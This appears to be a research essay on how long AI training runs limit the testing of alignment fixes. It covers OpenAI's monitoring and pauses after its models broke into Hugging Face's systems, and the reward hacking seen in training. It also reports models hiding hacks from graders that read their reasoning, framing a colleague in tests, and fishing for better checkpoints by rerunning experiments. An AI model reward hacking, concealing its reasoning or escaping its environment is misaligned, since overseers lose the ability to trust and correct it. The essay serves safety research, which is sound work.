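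Real tests aren't independent, partly because researchers learn from failure, as Anthropic's did in the blackmail case. Suppose the chance of success is 30 percent on the first test and rises by 10 points after each failure. The probability of at least one success is then 0.92 with four tests and 0.58 with two. The gap is wider than with independent tests because the developer loses the later tests, which benefit most from earlier failures.

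A shared mistake has the opposite effect. Suppose researchers have a 40 percent chance of having diagnosed the fault correctly. If they are right, each fix works 75 percent of the time, and if they are wrong, no fix works. The first test still has a 30 percent chance of success. But the chance of at least one success rises only to 38 percent with two tests and 40 percent with four, so the third and fourth tests add almost nothing. After two failures, the chance that the diagnosis is correct has fallen from 40 percent to 4 percent, and the researchers should look for a different cause instead of trying another fix of the same type.

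Repeating nearly the same test can be harmful. When the models in Epoch AI's test failed to find a better training method, they reran almost identical runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The same thing can happen by accident with alignment fixes. If a useless fix has a 5 percent chance of looking successful in any one test, it has a 19 percent chance of looking successful at least once in four tests.

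Choosing better tests can make up for running fewer of them. Two independent tests with a 51 percent chance of success each have about the same chance of at least one success as four with a 30 percent chance each. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. On each of eight research problems, each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent carried them out. Sherburn compared how much computation the models and human experts needed to reach the same score when experiments were run one after another. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

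That is encouraging for developers with time for only a few tests, but the evidence comes from a much smaller scale. Each attempt had a budget of 40 hours on an H100 chip, so a researcher could see several results within days and adjust, whereas a full-scale test provides one result after weeks or months. The benchmark also covers AI research in general, and skill at choosing experiments that raise a score may not carry over to finding the cause of an unwanted behaviour.

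### Faster progress means more tests but larger steps

Faster algorithmic progress lowers the limit on run length, from 8.6 months if algorithms improve threefold a year to 4.8 months if they improve ninefold. A developer that always trained up to the limit could then do 2.5 runs a year instead of 1.4.

At the limit, a run lasts one over the combined growth rate of hardware and algorithms, so effective compute per dollar always grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, from the start of one run to the start of the next. Faster progress therefore shortens runs and allows more tests per year, but models change just as much between tests. A hundredfold improvement takes 4.6 runs at any pace of progress. This is an inference from the formula, not a finding of Sevilla and colleagues.

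Including the overhead makes the result worse. The table shows how much effective compute per dollar grows from the start of one run to the start of the next.

| Schedule | Algorithms improve 3× a year | Algorithms improve 9× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at the limit, back to back | 2.7× | 2.7× |
| Runs at the limit, with a three-month pause after each | 3.9× | 5.1× |
| Three-month runs, back to back | 1.4× | 1.9× |

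With a three-month pause, models change more between tests when progress is faster, because researchers take just as long to diagnose a fault while algorithms improve more in that time. The last row may be the most realistic, since developers usually stop runs well before the limit. If they keep to three-month runs for commercial reasons, faster progress gives them no extra tests per year, and a tenfold improvement takes about 3.7 runs instead of 6.6.

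These figures are per dollar, so they leave out growing budgets. Budget growth adds less to the change between models when runs are short, so a developer that shortens its runs might gain a few tests per unit of total progress.

If the usual pace of progress doubled, a developer would fit two threefold improvements into a year, making ninefold progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of the usual pace, all between about 3 and 4 times a year. The pace may already have doubled at Anthropic, where the AI evaluation organisation METR studied the pace of research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and that AI was responsible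 for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

Outsiders can't check this estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also concerns AI progress as a whole rather than the rate at which algorithms improve. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold efficiency gains a year. He guesses that companies calculate such figures by asking how much computation last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. Calculating them this way makes progress look faster than it would be with a fixed amount of computation, because some methods help more in larger runs.

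### Whether retraining slows progress too

Run duration also limits how quickly AI can become more capable. If long runs delay dangerous models as well as alignment fixes, the period T grows with d, and the basic count overstates the harm.

Eth and Davidson (2025) examined this possibility in a Forethought analysis, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* In such an explosion, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software, which speeds up the next round of improvements without requiring more chips. They identified two possible bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a new model and the expense of experiments, and concluded that developers might find ways around both.

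Davidson's simplest calculation starts from an estimate that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. But to double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve each model's training time. They can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of a better model with the same computation. The total rises from five doublings to six, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. If the pace would double after only one efficiency doubling without retraining, retraining raises the total to two and slows acceleration much more.

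This calculation treats research and training as separate steps, although developers do research while a model trains. Davidson also assumes that training can use enough chips in parallel to finish in half the time, and notes that retraining could slow progress much more without that speedup. This is a serious caveat for the largest runs because batch size, communication and the length of RL rollouts all limit how much extra chips can shorten training.

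His second model gives a larger delay. It assumes that a developer has just spent 100 days training an AI that can fully automate AI research, and that software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The developer then splits its computation equally between finding better algorithms and continually retraining the AI. Under mid-range assumptions, capabilities in the model go to infinity after about 16 months, compared with five months if every new algorithm takes effect immediately. In reality, progress would run into some other limit first. If the initial run takes 30 days instead of 100, the 16 months falls to about 10.

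The two approaches differ mainly because the first assumes that developers gradually shorten their runs as progress speeds up, whereas in the second, full automation arrives while runs are still long. Retraining would therefore slow progress more if capability jumped suddenly.

Davidson was not studying alignment, but his results give a rough idea of how T and d interact. If each test has three months of overhead, about 2.5 tests fit into either 16 months with 100-day runs or 10 months with 30-day runs, because the longer runs slow progress by just enough to make up for the time they take. With one month of overhead, the shorter runs allow about five tests and the longer runs about 3.7. The comparison is loose because Davidson's model retrains continuously instead of in separate runs, but it shows why a developer can't assume that halving every run would double the number of fixes it could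 test before a given level of capability.

Davidson points out that running models more efficiently and improving post-training could allow very fast progress without retraining from scratch. A model could then become much more capable while still having a fault from its pretraining. The developer would reach the end of T without another chance to test a pretraining fix.

### A wait between models

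In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed lengthening this cycle by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely, but that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. One of his five principles for legislation is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.

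According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait that it may lengthen. Parekh reports that Anthropic's rule applies only to research that makes future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the new model from the first day.

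The rule restricts what a developer does with a new model but not when it starts the next run. A developer that had already designed its next run with the help of an older model could begin immediately, and the number of tests would stay the same. The table shows the opposite case, in which the next run is delayed by the full length of the wait. Runs and overhead take three months each.

| Wait after each run | Runs in 24 months | Time from the start of a run to the first run that can use its lessons |
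|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 months |
| 14 days | 6.9 | 7 months |
| 60 days | 4.8 | 10 months |
| 90 days | 4 | 6 months |

Waiting 90 days between runs halves the number of runs, but it lets researchers finish their work on each model before the next run begins. Every run can use the lessons of the one before it, and researchers learn those lessons as often as they would with no wait. The developer gives up only the extra trials that repeat known faults and needs half as much computation.

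In this example, a 60-day wait leaves researchers a month short of finishing their fix, so it misses the next run and has to wait for the one after. The developer would do better to delay for the extra month. Safety researchers could also use the new model to finish sooner. If they cut the overhead to two months, a 60-day wait would be long enough, and each lesson would reach the next run five months after the previous run began. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow, which could also shorten the overhead.

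The table fixes the period at 24 months, but the wait is meant to lengthen it. Suppose instead that models become dangerous after eight more runs, however long those take. Without a wait, the developer completes them in two years, in two interleaved sequences of four. With a 90-day wait, the eight runs take four years and form a single sequence, so the developer can correct its mistakes about twice as many times before reaching the same level of capability.

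That benefit depends on other developers waiting too. Parekh notes that Amodei considers even six weeks a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone has more time to study its own models, but its competitors determine when dangerous ones arrive. Amodei's proposed law would apply to every company at or near the frontier and block them from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. That rule could do more for alignment than a fixed wait, because the time between runs would depend on whether the fixes worked.

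## What developers do when a fault appears during a run

If developers find a fault in a checkpoint and correct it partway through a long run, the run limits alignment iteration less than a count of full-scale tests implies, because that count treats each run as a single trial with one result at the end. In the best-documented cases, developers paused training, changed the rest of the run, or saved the correction for a later model. None reported repeating a frontier run from the beginning. Some faults were discovered only after the run had ended, when most of these options were gone.

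### The options and what they cost

A developer that finds a fault during a run can start again, return to an earlier checkpoint, change the data or rewards and continue, repair the model afterwards, or leave the fault for the next run. Suppose a fault starts to develop on day 40 of a planned 90-day run, and researchers notice it on day 60. The table shows what the developer loses with each response if the researchers know at once how to fix the fault.

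| Response | Run or repair ends | Delay | What happens to the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start again with the fix | Day 150 | 60 days | Never develops, if the fix works |
| Return to the day-40 checkpoint and apply the fix | Day 110 | 20 days | Never develops, if day 40 was early enough |
| Apply the fix and continue | Day 90 | None | The model has 30 days to unlearn it |
| Finish the run, then repair the model for 10 days | Day 100 | 10 days | Develops for 50 days before the repair |
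| Leave it for the next run | Day 90 | None | Stays in this model |

Restarting a run loses all the training time since it began, while returning to a checkpoint loses only the time since the fault began. If the run were twice as long, and the fault began on day 80 and again took 20 days to notice, restarting would lose 100 days and returning to the checkpoint would still lose only 20. Longer runs therefore greatly increase the time lost by restarting, but not the time lost by returning to a checkpoint, as long as researchers notice faults equally quickly.

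Developers already go back to checkpoints for technical reasons, as the K2 team did after sudden jumps in the loss. Training software measures the loss at every step, so the team could see a jump almost immediately and pick a checkpoint from just before it. Cheating and deception aren't measured this way, so researchers have to test the saved checkpoints to find out when they began. If the behaviour is absent up to some point and present from then on, researchers can halve the range with each test by checking the middle checkpoint, so 64 checkpoints need about six tests. If the behaviour grows gradually, it has no clear starting point, and researchers have to decide how much of it to accept in the checkpoint they return to.

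In RL, a cautious developer could track how often the model reward hacks, meaning it scores well on a task without doing it as intended. If the rate started to climb, the developer would halt the run and look for tasks that the model had suddenly begun to pass. Reading those attempts should show how the model was exploiting the tasks. The developer could then repair every task with the same weakness and resume from a checkpoint saved before the climb. This discards little training if the climb began a few days ago, but a lot if it began near the start of the run.

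Changing the training partway through is faster than restarting the run. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that it had accidentally left out a training dataset and restored it later in the model's development. Whether this works as well as including the data from the start depends on how firmly the model has learned the habits the data should have prevented.

A correction made partway through a run is also a weaker test of a fix than a fresh run. It shows whether the change can reverse a behaviour the model has already learned, but the developer of the next model wants to know whether the change will prevent that behaviour. Thirty days of corrected rewards may be too short to remove a habit that the same rewards would have stopped from forming, so the developer might discard a good fix. The developer might also accept a fix that does not work, because the model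 may keep the habit but stop showing it in evaluations.

When the cause lies in an earlier stage, developers can often only repair the finished model. For example, every checkpoint from an RL run comes after pretraining, so none of them predates a problem that began there. Anthropic's experiments with the blackmail behaviour repaired existing models by training them further. Leaving the fault for the next run requires no extra work at first, but if runs are close together, the next one may have started before the fix is ready.

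The table also leaves out the time researchers need to diagnose the fault. Suppose this takes ten days. If the developer pauses the run during the diagnosis, every response finishes ten days later. If it keeps training and then returns to the day-40 checkpoint, it finishes at the same time as if it had paused, because it discards the ten extra days of training. If it keeps training and then applies the fix and continues, or if the alarm turns out to be false, it finishes ten days earlier than if it had paused. Pausing therefore never saves calendar time, but a developer has other reasons to do it, such as saving computation, preventing the fault from becoming more ingrained, or stopping a model that could do damage during training.

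### OpenAI's thresholds for intervention

The last of those reasons became a practical matter for OpenAI in 2026, after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during security evaluations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, commits the company to thresholds for responding to misaligned behaviour in RL runs. Depending on its severity, OpenAI will contain the behaviour immediately, mitigate it during training or mitigate it before the next run.

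These levels affect the schedule very differently. Containment stops the activity at once but doesn't change the model, so researchers still have to choose a fix before they resume. Mitigation during training could mean returning to a checkpoint, or changing the rewards and carrying on. Mitigation before the next run lets the current one finish with the fault in place. A developer under pressure to release a model has an incentive to put faults in this last category, so the choice of thresholds is very important. When the report came out, OpenAI was still developing the framework that would match particular behaviours to responses. Its examples of what might trigger escalation included attempts to get around boundaries, and unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs.

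OpenAI has been more specific about emergencies. Its monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute and examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

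This rule makes pausing the default, so teams need evidence to keep the activity going. Such pauses need not lengthen a run much. A six-hour pause every week would take up less than 4 percent of the time. Staff may still hesitate to stop a large run if they don't know whether they are allowed to. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It ultimately wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

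Monitoring itself probably slows training more than occasional pauses do. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation used to generate the output it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. In the RL run for Reflection AI's Beam, around four-fifths of the chips were generating rollouts. In a run with the same proportions, monitoring every rollout would add about 16 percent to the total computation. A four-week run on a fixed number of chips would take about four and a half days longer. A developer could avoid the delay by adding chips, since monitors can examine many rollouts at once.

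### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its RL for safety reasons twice in 2026. The pause it announced in August was only partly a response to the break-in. On August 7 the company had determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, the level at which OpenAI's policy committed it to pausing development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra had no part in the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was the first time the company had paused any aspect of AI development because of safety concerns.

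Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. Later it paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and attack-test its research environments and to extend its monitoring. Many workloads involving Astra stayed paused longer, until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment work first.

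OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run while it trained and evaluated models at smaller scale. The hold was still in place on August 26, eight days after OpenAI announced it. Holding a run before it begins wastes less than interrupting it, because the developer has no completed training to discard and can use the chips for other work. The developer can also still change the run's design, but its evidence comes only from earlier or smaller models.

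OpenAI used the two-week pause mainly to repair the systems in which its models trained. Pausing updates leaves a model's parameters unchanged, and better isolation reduces the harm a model can do without changing how it tends to behave. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave misalignment as a reason for the slowdown, telling the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to the newsletter thezvi. To address the misalignment, OpenAI began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of RL for its most capable models. These techniques include rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour and training models to be honest about their own actions.

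OpenAI didn't report repeating the RL runs in which unwanted behaviour had grown. It quarantined the parameters of the internal research model mainly responsible for the break-in and began building many of the alignment improvements into its next generation of models. The fix for that research model's faults thus came before the next run rather than during training. OpenAI planned to check the fix partly through the smaller runs that preceded the large one, and through alignment evaluations throughout each model's life, including models it never releases.

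In the second pause, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access in September, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had barred internet access during frontier training by October 23, when it announced that it had resumed RL and the internal use of its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company tested the new barriers by having its strongest models try to break through them.

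That check was much quicker than a test of an alignment fix. Engineers can use an existing model to attack a training environment repeatedly as soon as they have built it. But they have to train a model to learn whether a new reward makes it behave better. This is probably why OpenAI could complete a security overhaul within weeks, while the evidence for better alignment depended on further training.

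### When the reward itself is wrong

Some faults come from a mistake in the training process, and correcting the mistake doesn't necessarily correct the model. Several developers have accidentally let a grader see the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers use this reasoning to detect bad intentions. If the score depends on this reasoning, the model can learn to write something more acceptable while behaving as before.

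Google measured this effect in a small run that wasn't part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's reasoning as well. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

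Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. If the number of hacks rose in line with the features associated with them, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Open hacks, which a reader of the reasoning could find, fell from 89 to 80, while silent hacks rose from 11 to 46.

Google found this by analysing an existing run and did not correct the model during training. To check the fix, it looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader, and found that the model mentioned its hacks about equally often throughout training. Because the runs were otherwise similar, this is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning its hacks. It also shows that removing the penalty prevents the problem in a new run. It doesn't show that a model that has already stopped mentioning its hacks will start again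 once the penalty is removed, which a developer would need to know before deciding to continue an affected run.

A mistake of this kind went further at Anthropic, where nobody noticed it while the company trained Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how rewards could depend on about 8 percent of the models' reasoning. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning.) OpenAI also disclosed in May 2026 that it had accidentally graded some reasoning.

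Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worries that these models' reasoning now gives a misleading picture of their alignment. Researchers might miss cheating, or see bad behaviour and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. Developers may also use a model's reasoning to begin training its successor, which could then inherit the problem. But Redwood notes that Anthropic's own case for the safety of its models doesn't rely much on readable reasoning, so Redwood doesn't treat the incidents as typical of how carefully Anthropic handles safety.

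If a fault can pass from one model to the next through training data, starting a new run isn't enough to remove it. The Deep Feed (2026) reports a harmless example at OpenAI, whose models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had given higher scores to answers with creature metaphors. Some of those answers then entered the supervised fine-tuning data, and the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Correcting the reward alone would have left the creature metaphors in the data, so a developer in this position has to fix both the reward and the data.

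### How long faults go unnoticed

OpenAI took months to explain why its models mentioned goblins so often, although the habit was easy to spot. It had internal reports of odd language in November 2025, when mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. It published its explanation at the end of April 2026, after training further models with the same habit.

Harmful behaviour is often harder to see. OpenAI began RL runs for several research models in May and June 2026. One of its teams noticed early signs of trouble in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant those signs were. An alert on July 19, almost eight weeks after the first signs, led to a full investigation. OpenAI reviewed its records only after that alert, and found that some kinds of cheating had become more common during a training run. According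 to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), models had sometimes received positive rewards for such behaviour, which can reinforce it.

Eight weeks is long compared with published RL runs. Reflection AI trained Beam with RL for about four weeks, and MiniMax trained M1 for three. With a delay like OpenAI's, either run would have finished before anyone understood the problem, too late to correct the run while it was under way. The developer could still have gone back to an early checkpoint but would have had to repeat most of the RL.

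Part of the difficulty is that a change in the rate of a rare behaviour is hard to detect in a small sample. Suppose a behaviour appears in one of every 10,000 rollouts at the start of a run and in four of every 10,000 later. A team that reviews 1,000 rollouts a day would see about one case every ten days at first and one every two and a half days later, so it would need weeks to be confident that the rate had risen. If automated monitors checked 100,000 rollouts a day, the daily count would rise from about 10 to about 40, and the team would notice almost at once. This helps explain why OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, despite the cost.

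Faults are also easier to find in hindsight, because researchers know what they are searching for. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising the behaviour involved. It reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That would have been a large improvement, but this tests the monitoring on the same incident that shaped it. The monitoring is likely to perform worse on a fault that nobody has seen before.

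Detecting a fault sooner helps with almost every response. In the 90-day example, if researchers noticed the fault after two days instead of 20, returning to a checkpoint would delay the run by two days instead of 20. If they changed the rewards and continued, the model would have 48 days to unlearn the behaviour instead of 30, and less of it to unlearn. A full restart would still lose 42 days, down from 60. Better monitoring therefore helps most with the responses that lose less time, which developers seem to use.

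### Whether longer runs make oversight easier

Longer runs might even be good for alignment if developers can intervene during training, as the forum post that tested Epoch AI's formula on 95 past runs briefly argues. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings as it trains, or stage temptations to see whether it misbehaves. A longer run gives them more time to do this and to act on what they find.

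The argument is most convincing if a developer trains the same model on fewer chips. Taking eight weeks to detect a fault uses up about 60 percent of a three-month run but only about 30 percent of a six-month run. In the six-month run, the fault would have affected much less of the model's training by the time anyone noticed, and the developer would have over four months left to correct it.

From 2020 to 2025, the computation done per day in frontier runs grew much faster than run duration, so researchers had more days in each run, but far more training happened on each day. Longer runs still give researchers more time to keep up if a model's behaviour changes at a similar rate to its capabilities, which depend more on how many times its training computation has doubled than on the total amount. At a constant pace, the last doubling takes half the run, which is 45 days of a 90-day run and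 90 days of a 180-day run, regardless of how many chips the developer uses.

A developer can also get that time by pausing the run. A 90-day run with 30 days of pauses takes as long as an uninterrupted 120-day run, but the developer can pause when researchers have something to investigate, whereas the longer run spreads its extra time evenly, including over weeks when nothing is wrong. During a pause, researchers can also study a model that isn't changing and finish their work before the fault grows.

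Developers don't always want to pause training. Anthropic once promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Such promises are hard to keep because rivals may continue training during a pause. A long run gives safety researchers time without stopping the work, which may make that time more dependable than a pause that management has to approve.

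Outside inspectors would benefit more clearly from longer runs, because they may have no power to pause a run and might not know it is happening. If inspectors visit a data center every 90 days, a 30-day run that begins at a random time has a one-in-three chance of being under way during a visit, while a run of 90 days or more is certain to be. The forum post makes a similar point about regulation. Run length would matter less, though, if inspectors monitored continuously or developers had to report large runs in advance.

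A developer that replaces two three-month runs with one six-month run gains these benefits but loses a fresh start. The longer run offers more opportunities to correct faults that researchers can see and that further training can reverse. It is worse for faults that emerge only near the end, since the next attempt takes twice as long, and for fixes that must be in place from the start. The benefit also depends on someone attending to signs of a fault. OpenAI's team had noticed such signs in late May, but the following weeks were of little use until the company understood what the signs meant.

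## How far a fix can be tested without repeating the full run

Developers can learn a lot about most alignment fixes within days by retraining a finished model, repeating part of a run or training a smaller model. These substitutes work best for fixes that add training data, such as examples of good behaviour, and worst for fixes that leave something out of pretraining. They also save less time as RL gets longer, because a developer that skips pretraining may still need weeks of RL.

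Beam, Reflection AI's open model, is a realistic basis for comparison. Its pretraining and mid-training took about 26 days and its RL about 28. The table estimates how long each substitute would take on the same schedule. The fine-tuning time comes from Olmo 3. The small model has a tenth of Beam's parameters, trains on a tenth as much text and uses the chips as efficiently as Beam does.

| Test | Days of training | Days if full RL follows | What it can't show |
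|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a finished model | 1.5 | Not applicable | Whether the fix would have prevented the fault |
| Run RL for a week on an existing base model | 7 | 28 | Behaviour that appears late in RL |
| Branch from a late checkpoint and repeat 1 percent of pretraining | 0.2 | 28 | The effect of removing data the model has already read |
| Repeat mid-training | 4 | 32 | The effect of a change early in pretraining |
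| Pretrain a small model | 0.2 | Depends on the RL | Whether the result holds at full size |
| Repeat the full run | 26 | 54 | |

RL can undo a change to the base model, so a developer often needs to test the model after RL. In that case, repeating only mid-training before RL shortens the test from 54 days to 32. The reduction would have been much larger for Olmo 3, where an extra day of base training followed by all of the post-training would have taken ten days instead of 56.

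### Fine-tuning a finished model

Fine-tuning shows whether further training can change a behaviour that a model already has. Anthropic used it to compare its remedies for blackmail. The main risk is that the change is shallow. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) cites evidence that language models resist later training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) notes that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can undo the existing safeguards on open models.

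A developer can test whether a fix holds by briefly training the repaired model on harmless data and seeing whether the fault returns. If it does, the developer has learned within days that the fix is weak. A fix that passes may still fail during a long RL run, which changes the model in ways that a little harmless training does not.

### A short RL run

A developer can test a new reward or a new set of tasks by running RL for a few days on an existing base model. Research on reward hacking provides some of the best public evidence on how informative such runs are. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in its production coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders couldn't tell whether this depended on Anthropic's models and methods, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to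 120 billion parameters (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026).

The models trained on hard programming problems with three loopholes. One let a program exit and report success before the tests checked its answer. Some models learned about the loopholes from a prompt that also asked them not to use any. Others learned from about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as blog posts and news articles, before RL began.

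With the prompt, all four models learned to hack at most of the settings Golechha and colleagues tried. With the documents alone, both Olmo models did, but neither of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did. The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One model framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials of one test, but the highest overall misalignment score in any reported run was 14.8 percent. The hacking seen in Anthropic's models was therefore easy to reproduce in open models, but the wider misbehaviour was only partly reproduced.

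The remedy carried over even less well. Inoculation prompting tells a model during training that a bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting, so that the model doesn't learn to think of itself as bad. Anthropic got clearer results with it than Golechha and colleagues, who tried six versions of the prompt on the 7-billion-parameter model. The model learned to hack with every version, and misalignment on the two most sensitive tests was highest with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against the remedy because they did only one run for each prompt. They had also penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, and later found that misalignment was more common without that penalty, so there may have been little misalignment for the prompts to prevent.

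Tice and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as one of the best available defences against this kind of spreading misalignment, along with activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity directly. They also tested better pretraining data and found that it did not prevent this misalignment.

The replication also shows three ways in which a short RL run can mislead:

- **It may end at the wrong time.** In several long runs, the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to almost nothing, and it then learned to hack again more reliably. A developer that stopped during the collapse might conclude that the hacking had gone away.
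- **One run may be unrepresentative.** Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, framed the colleague in 65 and 39 percent of trials.
- **A minor setting can hide the fault.** With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the 7-billion-parameter model hacked about as often, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

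A developer can deal with the last two problems by running many short tests with different seeds and settings, which it can't do with a run that takes a month and most of its chips. Outside researchers increasingly have to rely on small tests. Lambert warns that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming too expensive for them, as pretraining already was in early 2023.

### Adding data late in pretraining

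For a fix that adds data, a developer can start from a late checkpoint instead of a new model. Tice and colleagues tested this with documents about AI systems, which were the only thing they varied between models. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, and training it on about 550 billion tokens took around 20,000 chip-hours.

Tice and colleagues trained one model on data that included about 1 percent synthetic text in which an AI facing a high-stakes decision behaves well, often after considering a harmful option. They trained another with the same amount of text about AI systems that choose the harmful option. For a third, they filtered out most discussion of AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned choice. Some scenarios resembled situations in the synthetic documents, and others did not. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned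 option before post-training.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Much of the benefit survived post-training. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The gap narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25.

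But this post-training was much lighter than a frontier model would get. The fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1 percent as many as pretraining. There was no RL, which took more computation than pretraining did for Beam. The safety data in the fine-tuning was mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the deception and power-seeking in the scenarios. If a developer aimed its post-training at those faults, the pretraining data might add less.

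Adding the synthetic documents late worked almost as well as including them throughout pretraining. Tice and colleagues trained a copy of the ordinary base model on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. After post-training, it chose the misaligned option 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model trained on such documents throughout. The extra training was less than 1 percent of the base model's and used about a tenth as much synthetic text as the other model. Tice and colleagues ran each version only once, so the two-point difference may be chance.

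A late branch predicted the side effects less accurately. The model with good examples throughout lost 11 points on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, while the late branch lost two. On MMLU, which covers knowledge of many subjects, that model lost two points and the late branch lost six. A developer would therefore learn less from a branch about how much a fix reduces capability than about whether it works.

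Documents about misaligned AI had opposite effects depending on when they were added. A model trained on them throughout pretraining behaved worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better after it. Adding the same kind of text late led to lasting increases in misalignment. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. A developer deciding whether to remove such text from pretraining could therefore reach the wrong conclusion by relying on a late branch or by evaluating only the base model.

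Repeating mid-training may also reveal part of what RL would do. In a September 2026 conversation published by Patel, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra, discussed why RL works better than many had expected. According to a Chinese summary by 张 (Zhang), *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, he thinks that synthetic reasoning data in mid-training takes a model about 80 percent of the way to its final RL checkpoint. If so, a four-day repeat of Beam's mid-training would show much of what the finished model could do. It would show less about reward hacking, which a model learns when RL rewards it.

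### Fixes that remove data

A developer can't use a late checkpoint to test the effect of removing pretraining data, because the model has already learned from that data. The developer has to train a new model, although it can be a small one.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered pretraining data to test whether this would keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which let harmless ones through. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

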